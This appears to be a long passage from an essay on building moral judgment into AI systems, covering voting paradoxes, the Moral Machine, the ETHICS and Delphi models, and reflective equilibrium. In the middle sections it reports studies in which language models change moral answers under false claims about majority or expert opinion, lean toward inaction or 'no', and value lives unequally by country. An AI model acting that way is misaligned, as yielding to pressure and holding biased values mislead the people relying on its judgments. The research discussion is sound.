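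Temkin has at least shown that people can arrive at a cycle by thinking hard, so a cycle doesn't by itself prove carelessness. His argument gives little support to most survey cycles, which probably arise because the patients are nearly equal. It also doesn't tell a hospital what to do when A, B and C are all waiting. Whoever gets the kidney, another patient can complain that Nadia's principle put them ahead. The hospital needs a further rule for choosing among three, which her pairwise verdicts don't provide.

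### The consistent bigot

Coherence is even weaker as a sign that answers are right. A participant could openly rank every patient of his own race ahead of all others, and rank patients of the same race by years of life gained. If he compared every pair of eight patients this way, his 28 choices would contain no cycles and his coefficient of consistency would be 1. Lund and colleagues' filters would keep him but might remove a thoughtful participant who finds the patients hard to rank.

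A wider search for inconsistency might catch many bigots, because they rely on false beliefs about other races or would object to the same treatment themselves. But in *Freedom and Reason* (1963), R. M. Hare described a Nazi so fanatical that he would accept being killed if he turned out to be Jewish. Such people are rare, but Hare admitted that he could not refute this one by consistency alone.

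Perfectly consistent choices can still be wrong. If someone reverses every choice in a perfectly consistent set, the result is also perfectly consistent, and the two sets can't both be right. Eight patients can be ranked without ties in 40,320 ways, all free of cycles, and if one ranking is correct, the other 40,319 contain mistakes. *Human brains construct individualized global rankings from identical few-shot learning input*, an experiment on learned rankings, classes some sets of three judgments as "self-consistent but incorrect". The researchers could do this because they knew the correct order.

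Consistent answers are still good evidence that a participant wasn't clicking at random. Someone who flipped a coin to choose between each pair of eight patients would avoid a cycle only about once in 6,700 attempts. But a consistent participant may have been following a prejudice.

### Majorities that go in a circle

A group can be incoherent even if every member is coherent. Suppose three people vote on the patients in the table. Una cares only about years gained, so she ranks them A, B, C. Victor cares only about waiting time and ranks them C, A, B. Wendy cares only about dependents and ranks them B, C, A. Una and Victor prefer A to B, Una and Wendy prefer B to C, and Victor and Wendy prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Nadia's cycle has the same structure, with features in place of voters.

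The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. When there is a cycle, whoever sets the order of votes can decide the outcome. If the group first votes between A and B and then puts the winner against C, C gets the kidney. If the group starts with B and C, A gets the kidney, and if it starts with C and A, B does.

Cycles may not be common. If three voters each ranked three patients at random, 12 of the 216 possible combinations, or about 6 percent, would produce a cycle. Real voters share many opinions, which usually makes cycles rarer, but designers run surveys on contested cases, where voters share fewer opinions.

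Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no voting rule avoids this kind of trouble completely. He showed that no rule meets four conditions at once: it always turns people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking, it respects unanimous preferences, it ranks any two options only by how people rank those two, and it doesn't simply follow one person. Saari (2021), in *Seeking consistency with paired comparisons*, traces the difficulty to treating each pair as a separate task. A majority vote on A and B does not use the fact that Una's choice belongs to a ranking that also includes C.

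The Borda count uses whole rankings. With five options, it gives four points to each voter's favourite, three to the next, and so on. It never produces a cycle, but removing a losing option can change the winner. In a two-voter example from Noothigattu and colleagues, one voter ranks the options x, u, v, y, w and the other ranks them y, w, x, u, v. Option x wins with 6 points to y's 5. If u and v drop out, y wins with 3 points to x's 2, although neither voter has changed their mind about x and y.

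### The Moral Machine

The largest attempt to collect moral choices from the public is the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should spare. Visitors see 13 dilemmas in a session, with 20 kinds of character, including a pregnant woman, a male athlete and a dog. *The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences overall were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

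The team also grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their average answers and found three broad clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and many European countries, the Eastern includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern includes much of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was strongest in the Southern cluster and much weaker in the Eastern cluster than in the other two. A global average would therefore give age a weight that fits neither the Eastern nor the Southern cluster well.

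The sample was huge but not representative. Visitors chose to take part, and most of those who described themselves were college-educated men in their twenties or thirties. More answers from the same kind of visitor would make the estimates more precise but no more representative of a country's population.

Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray objected in 2020 that the website made people choose between victims without letting them ask for equal treatment. When they offered that option, most people wanted cars to ignore features such as gender and social status, a preference that forced choices had again hidden. Abby Everett Jaques argued in 2019 that the website's users were answering the wrong question, because programming a car means adopting a policy for thousands of crashes. A person might spare a child in one crash and still reject a general policy of steering towards old people.

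The data also conflict with stated principles. In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by the German government ruled out choosing victims by age or gender. A system that matched the website's answers would break that rule, and collecting more answers wouldn't show whether the rule or the answers should change.

Noothigattu and colleagues built their voting system on an earlier portion of these data, and merged the visitors' individual models by averaging their weights. The car picks the option with the highest score under the average weights. Because each option gets a single score, the system can't produce a cycle, and removing a losing option doesn't change the winner. Within their summary model, the team proves that the chosen option is an acceptable winner under every voting rule that treats voters and options symmetrically and never penalises an option for gaining support.

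But the averaging removes conflicts before any vote takes place. If the patients in the table score 3, 2 or 1 on each feature, from best to worst, and Una, Victor and Wendy each give a weight of 1 to the feature they care about, the average weights are equal and every patient scores 2. The three patients tie, although a vote between any two of them would produce a two-to-one majority.

Averaging also gives more influence to people who answer more predictably. In the team's model, when nothing else differs, someone with a weight of 2 on youth spares the younger person about 98 percent of the time, and someone with a weight of −0.8 spares the older person about 79 percent of the time. If one voter has a weight of 2 and two have a weight of −0.8, the average is (2 − 0.8 − 0.8)/3, or about 0.13, so the system spares the younger person. Yet two of the three voters usually spare the older person,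 and the three together would do so in about 53 percent of their choices.

Such reversals were rare in the team's tests. The averaged model picked the same winner as the combined individual models 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent with ten. These figures compare fitted models with each other, so they don't show how well the individual models match what visitors believe. The team estimated 23 weights per visitor from about 14 choices. In its simulations with 20 features, even 30 choices per voter led to the right winner only 74.6 percent of the time.

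The team itself asks whether gender and profession should count at all. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the theory to more voting rules but leaves another problem for future work: people might gain by lying about their preferences or voting several times.

### What a majority label hides

Many datasets keep only the most popular answer to each question. A 51 percent majority and a 99 percent majority then produce the same label, and a system learns both answers as equally correct. The label also omits who disagreed. Suppose 900 healthy people and 100 dialysis patients judge a new allocation rule. If 495 of the healthy people and 10 of the patients approve, the rule has a majority of 505 to 495 and is labeled "acceptable", even though nine in ten patients objected.

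A group's verdict also leaves out the reasons behind it. In *Are You the A-hole?*, Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues (2026) tried to recover those reasons from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask who was at fault. The forum takes its official verdict from the most upvoted comment after 18 hours. The team calls this the majority label, although it may not match the verdict in most of the comments.

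The team chose 600 posts on which commenters were sharply divided. A language model recorded whether each comment implied that the poster had caused harm, intended it, shown empathy or apologised, and rated the quality of the comment's reasoning. A program then weighed the comments to settle each of these points and applied fixed rules to reach a verdict. Its verdicts differed from the forum's 62 percent of the time and tended to be harsher. Independent human evaluators agreed with the system 86 percent of the time.

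This shows how much a verdict can depend on the method of combining opinions, but it doesn't show that the new verdicts are right. The team weights comments on a scale from 2 to 50, so one highly rated comment can outweigh 24 poorly rated ones. The designers decided what counts as good reasoning, and a language model applied their standard.

Voting on reasons can also produce a verdict that most people reject. Under the team's rules, a poster is solely at fault if he caused harm and meant to. Suppose one commenter thinks he did both, another thinks he caused harm by accident, and a third thinks he meant harm but caused none. If their votes count equally, a majority believes he caused harm and a majority believes he meant to, so the rules find him solely at fault, though only one of the three commenters does. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that such conflicts affect a wide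 class of voting methods. A designer who keeps people's reasons still has to decide whether to combine the reasons or the verdicts.

### Error or reasonable disagreement

Disagreement may mean that some of the judges are wrong. Condorcet's 1785 work also contains the best-known argument for trusting majorities in that case. If 101 people judge independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. That falls to about 2 percent if a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40 percent. Sidgwick thought the truth was the same for everyone, so he saw disagreement as a sign that someone was wrong and a reason for doubt.

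Disagreement may also be reasonable. John Rawls argued in *Political Liberalism* (1993) that careful, well-meaning people will go on disagreeing about values, because moral concepts are vague, people weigh the same considerations differently, and they have learned different things from experience. If he is right, Una, Victor and Wendy may each hold a defensible view of what matters in allocating kidneys. LaCroix (2026) similarly argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that designers have to ask for whom an AI system is aligned, because developers, users and the people it affects often want different things.

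Asking people the same question more than once can help separate disagreement from noise. On one of Boerstler and colleagues' difficult pairs, 63 percent of choices favoured patient A, so two choices from different people would differ about 47 percent of the time. Average stability on that pair was about 86 percent, so two choices from the same person would differ at most about 24 percent of the time. At least roughly half of the disagreement was therefore between people who held to different answers. But stable disagreement isn't always reasonable, since a bigot can answer consistently.

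A designer can also check whether people disagree about facts or values. If they disagree because some think heavy drinkers rarely survive a transplant, she can give everyone the medical facts and ask again. If they still differ over whether past drinking should count against a patient, the medical facts can't settle the disagreement. She then has to judge whether both views are defensible, which she can't do by counting the people on each side.

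Even if both views are defensible, only one patient can get the kidney. A hospital could give it to A every time because 63 percent of choices favoured A, hold a lottery that gives A a 63 percent chance, or toss a coin because reasonable people disagree. These policies treat the minority very differently, and participants who chose between A and B did not say which policy they would accept.

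## Moral judgments learned by language models

People's answers to moral surveys change over time, depend on wording and conflict with one another. A designer might hope to get better data from learned judgments, meaning those made by a trained model. A model can answer a million questions without the fatigue that affects human respondents, and it can be trained on data from far more people than researchers could recruit for a survey on kidney allocation.

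A model fitted to human judgments can be more accurate than the judgments themselves. In 1970 the psychologist Lewis Goldberg fitted simple statistical models to clinicians' judgments about which patients were psychotic and which were neurotic. Most of the models matched the patients' actual diagnoses slightly better than the clinicians they imitated, because a model applies a clinician's own policy more consistently. Researchers who train moral models have no equivalent of these diagnoses and can check their models only against more human judgments.

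### Predicting clear cases

In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (2020), Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues built ETHICS, a dataset of over 130,000 examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. Paid online workers wrote most of the cases, often in sets that differ by only a few words. In one pair, Eric sees a man running towards the lift and either holds the door or presses the button to close it. Other workers relabelled each case, and the team discarded those with low agreement. The team also included longer stories from a Reddit forum, but only if at least 100 people had voted and at least 95 percent agreed. They deliberately left out moral dilemmas, so the dataset mostly covers questions that a designer could answer without a survey.

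For everyday morality, a model's score is the share of labels it matches, and guessing gets 50 percent. For justice and duty, the model has to label every example in a group of related examples correctly. With four yes-or-no examples in a group, guessing succeeds about 6 percent of the time ((1/2)⁴).

RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model trained further on ETHICS, matched 90.4 percent of the everyday labels. It matched only 63.4 percent on a harder test, filtered to remove superficial clues. The best average across all five subjects was 71.0 percent on the ordinary test and 47.9 percent on the hard one. GPT-3, a much larger 2020 model given only a few examples, averaged 39.3 and 32.3 percent on the same two tests.

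For well-being, the model learned to score situations from people's choices of the more pleasant of two. Training used the same formula as the Bradley–Terry model, but a neural network computed the scores instead of a weighted sum. RoBERTa-large gave "My cup is half full" a score of 0.2 and "My cup is half empty" a score of −1.7. The difference of 1.9 implies that people would choose the half-full cup about 87 percent of the time, since 1 / (1 + e^(−1.9)) ≈ 0.87.

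A score that changes with framing may be a good prediction, because people respond to framing too. But it would be a bad goal for a machine, which could raise the score by describing the cup differently. Other scores were mistakes few people would make. Winning $100,000 scored higher than winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth scored higher than a severe car accident.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether a model's uncertainty could separate about 1,000 disputed cases from clear ones. They measured how often a randomly chosen disputed case got a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen clear one. Guessing would score 50 percent, and the three models they report scored 56, 58 and 69 percent. These models could imitate a consensus fairly well, but their uncertainty was a poor guide for a designer trying to find where people disagree.

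### Delphi and its critics

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues described Delphi, a language model, in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021) and again in a 2025 journal article. They trained it on 1.7 million moral judgments drawn from ETHICS and four other datasets. A user types a short description of an act, and Delphi returns a phrase such as "It's wrong". It classed killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as OK, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On examples outside its training data, Delphi matched people's judgments 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 60.2 percent for GPT-3.

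The public sent Delphi more than four million queries, and critics soon objected to the whole project. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, argue roughly as follows:

1. A model trained to predict people's moral verdicts can at best mimic the population that supplied them.
2. Average opinion is not a system of ethics, because people form and revise their ethics through debate and dissent from accepted norms.
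3. A system that outputs moral verdicts prescribes how people ought to act, even if its designers meant only to describe opinion.
4. So Delphi puts average opinion in the place of ethics.

They also point out that diverse opinions are welcome in a description of what people think but cause trouble in a guide to action, because a guide faithful to conflicting labels would contradict itself. The published version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022), applies the critique more generally to methods for automating ethical decisions from text.

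Some of Talat and colleagues' criticisms of Delphi concern the data. Delphi's answer to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "It's bad", which is sensible health advice but not really a moral judgment. One of its test phrases was "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger", which could mean that the cheeseburger is the weapon or that the victim has one. In the source datasets that recorded annotators' demographics, most annotators were white and lived in the United States. Even a clear description may not be enough, since Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which people resolved dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper.

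The third premise is too strong as stated, since a pollster who predicts that most voters will support the death penalty isn't recommending it. But the premise holds for Delphi, because its output took the form of an opinion ("It's wrong") rather than a report of opinions ("Eighty of a hundred people called this wrong"). It also holds for any system that acts on such verdicts, whatever form they take.

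Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi is a descriptive model, built from the bottom up out of people's judgments. They draw on John Rawls, who thought that sometimes a theory should change to fit common sense, and sometimes people should reject a widely held belief because it is unjust. In their account, Delphi supplies only the common sense, and they admit that it still has biases and inconsistencies. This is a good answer to the charge that they confuse average opinion with ethics. But it also implies that people's judgments are not fixed data that a system must fit, because a theory of justice may overrule them.

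### The same verdict for different reasons

Newer models match people's verdicts without training on a particular dataset. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked whether such models also give the same reasons as people. They chose 500 cases from ETHICS, 100 from each subject, and had three of five annotators judge each case. Seven language models judged the same cases. The three strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, all from 2025, matched the majority of the annotators in 88.3 to 88.9 percent of cases.

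Pairs of annotators agreed 88.1 percent of the time. With three annotators and two possible answers, this implies that about 18 percent of the cases split two to one, so the "human" answer in those cases depended on a single vote. It also implies that a typical annotator matched the majority, which included her own vote, about 94 percent of the time. The models therefore came close to the annotators.

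For three of the five subjects, people and models also chose reasons from a fixed list. In one case, someone asks a driver whether he is supposed to pay cash at the toll booth, and he answers, "No because I stole this car." Every annotator and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the three annotators marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, but all the models marked it as morally wrong. Across the cases about duties, annotators most often chose "irrelevant", at 37.9 percent, while the three strongest models chose "morally wrong" 57.0 percent of the time. Annotators also cited promise-keeping more than any other principle in these cases, and the models cited it much less.

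Such differences could matter in new cases. Suppose a man promises his dying aunt that he will look after her roses, then lets them die after her death, when nobody is left who would mind. A system that condemns broken promises only when they cause harm would not condemn him, even though its judgments had matched people's in every case where a broken promise hurt someone.

The annotators didn't agree much about reasons either. Machidon's team measured overlap by dividing the number of principles two judges both chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If one judge picks harm and dishonesty and the other picks harm and disrespect, they share one principle out of three, for an overlap of 0.33. In everyday cases the average overlap was 0.42 between two annotators and only slightly lower, 0.35, between an annotator and a model. The three strongest models overlapped with each other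 far more, at 0.69.

The paper is right that a model's agreement with people's verdicts doesn't show that it shares their reasons, but the same is true of two people who agree. Its more important finding is that the models differed from people in a consistent direction and resembled one another. However, five annotators with a broadly Central European background are a small sample. The reasons a model gives also may not be what produced its verdict. The same is true of people, since some participants in the kidney study misdescribed their own priorities.

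### Whether models give way to pressure

A survey participant might reasonably change her mind after hearing a good argument, but being told that most people chose A is a weak argument. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested nine models released in 2024 or 2025, including GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. They rewrote 2,000 moral questions from ETHICS and 1,000 factual questions to have two options each, then asked each question with and without a note claiming that experts, or a large majority, had chosen a particular option.

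A note could push a model towards the benchmark answer (helpful) or away from it (misleading). The beneficial rate is how often a model with a wrong answer switched after a helpful note. The harmful rate is how often a model with a right answer switched after a misleading one. The compliance asymmetry, A, is the beneficial rate divided by the harmful rate, so it is above 1 if a model is more easily corrected than misled.

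With strongly worded notes, the average beneficial and harmful rates were 40.2 and 31.8 percent on factual questions, and 36.8 and 37.1 percent on moral questions. The nine models' average value of A was 1.58 for facts and 1.04 for morality. The gap was wider for GPT-4o, at 3.26 and 1.17. Asking the models to reason briefly before answering raised both moral rates to about 51 percent, while telling them not to follow outside opinion cut both to about 17 percent. Neither instruction restored a clear preference for helpful notes.

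Kim and Flanigan conclude that models comply blindly with moral pressure, regardless of its direction. Their baseline results make this hard to accept. Before any pressure, the models matched the moral benchmark 50.3 percent of the time on average, which is no better than guessing, and GPT-4o matched it 48.6 percent of the time. Yet GPT-4o matched 94.3 percent of the everyday labels in *JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka 2025), a Japanese dataset built on the same plan as ETHICS. Something in the rewritten questions seems to have made the models' answers unrelated to the answer key.

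If so, we should expect an asymmetry near 1. Suppose someone had filled in the key by tossing coins, and a model switches 37 percent of the time whatever the note recommends. Its beneficial and harmful rates will both be about 37 percent, even if its moral judgment is excellent, because the key labels notes "helpful" or "misleading" at random.

The study's check on ambiguous questions supports this suspicion. Kim and Flanigan looked separately at questions on which at least seven of the nine models initially agreed. For factual questions, about 78 percent of the answers in this group matched the benchmark, up from 69 percent overall. For moral questions, the figure was still only about 51 percent. The models may have shared some habit, such as picking the first option, or the answer key may have been faulty. The experiment therefore shows that a bare claim about what others think often changes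 these models' moral answers, but it doesn't show that the models can't tell good advice from bad.

### Biases and fitted utilities

A model can also have stronger biases than the people it learned from. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared people with models from 2024, including GPT-4o. The models had a stronger preference for doing nothing than people did. Unlike people, most of them also leaned towards answering "no". Such a model may answer "no" both when someone asks whether she should report a colleague and when she asks whether she should keep quiet. The researchers traced these biases mainly to the further training that turns a model into a chatbot. If they are right, the biases didn't simply come from human writing, and better surveys alone would not remove them.

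Other researchers see signs that models are becoming more coherent. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, in *Utility Engineering* (2025), asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes described in a sentence or so. They then looked for scores that would explain the choices. In their model each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and

P(x chosen over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

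where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If x has an average of 2, y has an average of 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses x with probability Φ(1), or about 84 percent.

Larger models' choices fitted such scores better and contained fewer cycles. Disturbingly, GPT-4o's fitted scores implied that saving a life in some countries was worth several times as much as saving one in others.

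The fit depends on how researchers ask the questions. Mazeika's team presented each pair in both orders and combined the results. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes a model that always picks the first option appear indifferent, when it may have failed to compare the outcomes. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that leading models' answers to survey-style questions varied greatly with the format. They also warned that forcing a model to choose between lives from two countries can make it appear to rank those lives. Bigman and Gray raised the same objection to the Moral Machine.

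Kim and Flanigan cite a 2023 study by Nino Scherrer and colleagues in which language models' answers to moral scenarios varied with the phrasing, especially in ambiguous cases.

The two sets of results are compatible, because a large model can give nearly consistent answers within each format but different answers across formats. A designer would then have two coherent rankings and couldn't use coherence to decide which is right. None of these experiments tested a model released in 2026, so newer models may be more consistent.

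### Errors in the labels

Suppose a model does match human labels in every format. Its score still depends on the quality of the labels. If 10 percent of them are wrong, and a model gives the right verdict 95 percent of the time regardless of the label, it will match

0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86

of the labels. A model that copies every label, including the mistakes, will score 100 percent but be right only 90 percent of the time. The test therefore ranks the worse model first.

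The Japanese dataset has some cases where this could happen. Three or four workers checked each label, and the majority decided. Pointing a lit firework at the ground was labeled acceptable, but GPT-4o classed it as unacceptable. The score counts this as an error, though many parents would agree with GPT-4o. On questions about which of two situations makes people happier, the workers' agreement was only 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Takeshita and Rzepka dropped the examples on which the workers split, and they say the remaining labels don't necessarily show what is morally correct.

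Collecting more labels per question reduces the effect of random errors, but not of a bias that all the raters share. Suppose people rate an act from 0 to 100, and each rating equals the right answer plus a shared bias and a random error. If the random errors have a standard deviation of 20, the random error in the average of 100 ratings has a standard deviation of 20/√100 = 2. But if everyone rates the act 5 points too high, the average will also be about 5 points too high.

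People usually share part of their errors, because they have grown up with the same customs or read the same question. If any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ, then n people are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand people are worth about five, and so are a million. A model trained on a million labels can remove almost all the slips and hasty clicks, as Goldberg's models did, and still keep whatever prejudice the respondents had in common.

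A test on held-out labels won't reveal that prejudice, because the same people also supplied the training labels. The same problem arises when companies train chatbots on human ratings. Sharadin (2024) points out in *Morality first?* that this training relies on people to judge value correctly, so it can teach a model whatever its raters think. He contrasts a system that can weigh things with one that can be taught any opinion about their weight.

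### Whether a model is a further witness

If a model learned moral judgments only from a survey, its agreement with the survey is no further evidence that those judgments are correct. Suppose most participants say the younger patient should get the kidney, and a model trained only on their answers returns the same verdict. Designers may be tempted to count this as a second piece of evidence, but they would be like the person Wittgenstein imagined, who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that the news in it is true.

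In terms of probability, let T be the claim that the younger patient should get the kidney, L the labels, and M the model's verdict. If the labels alone determine the verdict, then

P(T | L and M) = P(T | L)

so someone who already knows the labels should be exactly as confident in T after seeing the verdict as before.

Language models also learn from books, court judgments and arguments that no survey participant had read, so their verdicts can add something to a small survey. It is hard to say how much, because the participants and the writers may share the same prejudices, and verdicts are hard to trace to their sources. Consulting several models doesn't help much either. The three strongest models in the study by Machidon and colleagues agreed with each other on 91.2 percent of verdicts, more than the annotators did. But these models probably learned from much of the same text, so their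 agreement may be little more evidence than one model's answer.

### What a model can add

A model is more useful when it disagrees with the labels, because the disagreements can help people find slips. Suppose 10,000 labels include 500 slips, and a model trained on other labels disagrees with 800 of the 10,000, including 400 of the slips. If people recheck only those 800, half of them will be slips, compared with 5 percent of the whole set. This method would find cases like the firework label, but not a prejudice that runs through all the labels, because the model would have learned it too.

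A model can also search for conflicts between what people say and what they choose, like the one between Omar's stated principle and his ranking of patients. It can check the comments and choices of ten thousand participants much faster than a researcher could. Omar would still have to decide whether to give up the principle or the ranking, and his reasons would be new evidence.

New cases may be the most valuable thing a model can supply. The three cases about the bear show more about what matters to people than three unrelated cases would, because they differ only in why someone kills it. If most participants count heavy drinking against a patient, a model could describe a patient who stopped drinking ten years ago, one who started after her child died, and one whose heart and liver are unharmed. Participants' answers would help show whether they care about recovery, blame or the patient's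 chances.

These uses require people's own answers, so designers should collect them before showing anyone the model's predictions. Otherwise participants may follow the model, and their agreement with it will be even less informative.

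## Revising intuitions through reflection

Omar, whose ranking of kidney patients contradicted his own principle, can reconsider, which a system trained on his answers can't do. He may decide that life expectancy matters after all, or that he ranked the patients carelessly.

Moral philosophers call the systematic version of this process reflective equilibrium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, it is the dominant method in moral and political philosophy, and philosophers probably use it whenever they support a principle with arguments and examples. It is also the main alternative to treating intuitions as fixed data.

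### Goodman, Rawls and Daniels

Nelson Goodman described the idea in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) to explain what justifies rules of inference. People accept a rule because it produces inferences they accept, and accept an inference because it follows their rules. Goodman thought this circle was harmless because people can correct either side, by changing a rule that leads to a conclusion nobody can believe or dropping an inference that breaks a rule nobody wants to give up.

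John Rawls named the method of reflective equilibrium and brought it into ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts by keeping only the moral judgments she made when she knew the relevant facts, was neither frightened nor upset, and had nothing to gain from the answer. Rawls called these considered judgments, and he also allowed her to discard any she made with hesitation. She then proposes principles that would explain the judgments, looks for conflicts between the two, and revises whichever she has less reason to keep. Norman Daniels, in an earlier entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the best end point as a set of judgments, principles and theories that people are no longer inclined to revise.

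The filters are controversial. Suppose a man on the far right is sure of his nationalism but feels, without much confidence, that foreigners deserve equal treatment. If he drops every hesitant judgment, he loses the ones most likely to help him correct his views. Leaving out judgments people make when upset may also beg a moral question, since some would say anger helps people notice injustice. David Lewis took a more permissive view, on which philosophers start from all their opinions and try to bring them into equilibrium.

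A person who only fits principles to her initial judgments, with minor corrections, reaches a narrow reflective equilibrium. In the wide version, which Daniels developed in 1979, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about topics such as psychology and the role of morality in society.

Rawls called some convictions "provisional fixed points", such as the convictions that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust. He expected any acceptable principle of justice to agree with them. They differ from fixed data, which prevail in every conflict, because people can give them up if someone finds a better reason to do so. People also treat a judgment this way only after reflection, whereas a training set can give a hasty click the same status as a lifelong conviction.

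In the first edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls wrote that people might want to change their judgments even when their principles fit them perfectly. A man might discover that all his judgments about which neighbours to trust follow the principle "trust people who talk like me", and be ashamed of it. An engineer who fitted a model to the man's answers would regard the same discovery as a success. Rawls contrasted ethics with astronomy, where nobody can change how the planets move to suit a more attractive theory. *Against Reflective Equilibrium?*, a set of lecture notes on moral psychology, points out that Rawls cut the remark about changing judgments from the 1999 edition.

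### A conflict about drinking

Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, gives the example of someone who is considering the principle that lying is always wrong but judges that a particular lie would not be wrong. Most people would quickly give up the principle, but it is harder to decide what to revise when the question is how to allocate kidneys.

Suppose Helen sits on a hospital committee that has to write a rule for breaking ties between kidney patients. She thinks that a heavy drinker should come after someone who hardly drinks, that a climber who damaged her kidneys in a fall should not come after someone who stays at home, and that poverty should never count against a patient. She also feels that one man should go to the bottom of the list, but she sets that judgment aside because he shouted at her this morning.

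To explain her view about drinking, Helen proposes that people who damaged their own health should go last. But this principle also puts the climber last, because she knew that climbing was dangerous. Helen could limit the principle to bad habits, but the only difference she can find between drinking and climbing is that she disapproves of drinking.

Helen tries another principle, that a kidney should go to whoever will gain the most years of life from it. This ranks the heavy drinker lower if drinking will shorten his life, and it doesn't penalise a climber who is otherwise healthy. It also implies that a man who stopped drinking ten years ago, and whose prospects are now as good as anyone's, should be treated like anyone else. Her first reaction is that he should still come second. When she asks herself why, she can only say that he brought his illness on himself. She has just refused to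 use that reason against the climber, so she gives up her judgment about him.

The new principle also has a problem. Patients from poor districts tend to die younger, so ranking patients by years gained would often put them behind richer patients. Helen is much surer that this is wrong than she is of the principle, so she changes the principle. Under the revised principle, the committee should count years gained but ignore differences that come from poverty. She still has to decide what to do about illnesses that poverty helped to cause, so she has not reached equilibrium yet.

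In the wide version, Helen would also look at research on addiction. If heavy drinkers have less control over their drinking than she assumed, she has another reason not to blame them. Daniels requires background theories to have some support besides the moral judgments they are supposed to back up, and studies of drinkers can provide it. If Helen believed that drinkers lack control only because she already wanted them to get kidneys, her belief would add no support for giving them kidneys.

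A survey of Helen on the first day would have recorded her verdict against the former drinker as a label. A system that had to fit that label would still penalise him after she changed her mind.

### How much weight a judgment should get

Helen gave up one judgment and kept another because she was surer of the second. Reflective equilibrium doesn't require numbers, but numbers show how it differs from treating judgments as fixed data.

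Suppose Helen's principles make it only 20 percent likely that verdict A is correct, where A is the verdict that a certain patient should get the kidney. She then considers the case carefully and judges in favour of A. How far this should move her depends on how often such judgments are right. If they are right 86 percent of the time, whichever verdict is correct, Bayes' theorem gives

P(A | judgment for A) = (0.2 × 0.86) / (0.2 × 0.86 + 0.8 × 0.14) = 0.172 / 0.284 ≈ 0.61

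So A is now more likely than not. If such judgments are right only 60 percent of the time, the probability of A is 0.12 / 0.44, or about 0.27, and Helen should still side with her principles. Treating the judgment as a fixed datum would set that probability to 1 in both cases.

The accuracy figures here are assumptions. Nobody has measured how often moral judgments are right, because nobody has a set of correct answers to check them against. In one kidney study, people's answers to a hard choice were about 86 percent stable, but stability only sets an upper limit on accuracy.

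The judgment also affects Helen's confidence in her principle. Suppose she was 80 percent confident in a principle that rules A out, and that A is correct if the principle is false. The more accurate judgment lowers her confidence to about 39 percent, and the less accurate one lowers it to about 73 percent. Treating either judgment as a fixed datum would lower it to zero, so one misread question could eliminate a principle that fits thousands of other judgments.

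Fixing the principle causes the opposite problem. If Helen starts out certain that A is wrong, she gives it a probability of 0. Multiplying 0 by 0.86 still gives 0, so no number of contrary judgments could change her mind.

Helen needs some basis for estimating how accurate judgments are, and background theories can provide one. For example, if psychologists find that a change of wording reverses judgments of a certain kind, she should give those judgments less weight.

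### Whether reflection can repair bad judgments

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that a person's confidence in a moral belief is no reason to think the belief credible. He later wrote that reflective equilibrium seemed to be no more than "a re-shuffling of one's initial prejudices". Singer makes a similar complaint, based on his argument that evolution produced the intuition against pushing a man off a footbridge. People's judgments can also vary with factors they consider irrelevant. Norbert Paulo argues in *The Unreliable Intuitions Objection Against Reflective Equilibrium* (*Journal of Ethics*, 2020) that philosophers don't escape this problem by saying that the method starts from other kinds of judgments as well as intuitions.

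*Against Reflective Equilibrium?* develops the objection using Greene's work on fast and slow thinking:

1. The moral judgments that people make without inference come indirectly from fast mental processes.
2. So someone who fits principles to these judgments is in effect describing how the fast processes work and generalising from them.
3. Fast processes gain speed by giving up accuracy, and are accurate enough only in a limited range of situations.
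4. So they will predictably go wrong outside that range, though nobody can yet say exactly where.
5. So reflective equilibrium will reliably produce some false conclusions.

The notes compare this to Aristotelian physics, which generalises from everyday experience. It works quite well for carts, which stop when nobody pushes them, but badly for planets.

The second premise describes narrow reflective equilibrium much better than wide. In the wide version, a theory about when fast processes fail is a reason to revise the judgments they produce. One could also exclude every judgment not known to be reliable, but according to the notes, this would leave only trivial judgments to work from. That would be a fair reply if people had to either accept a judgment fully or exclude it, but they can also give it a small weight, as with the judgment that moved Helen from 0.20 to 0.27.

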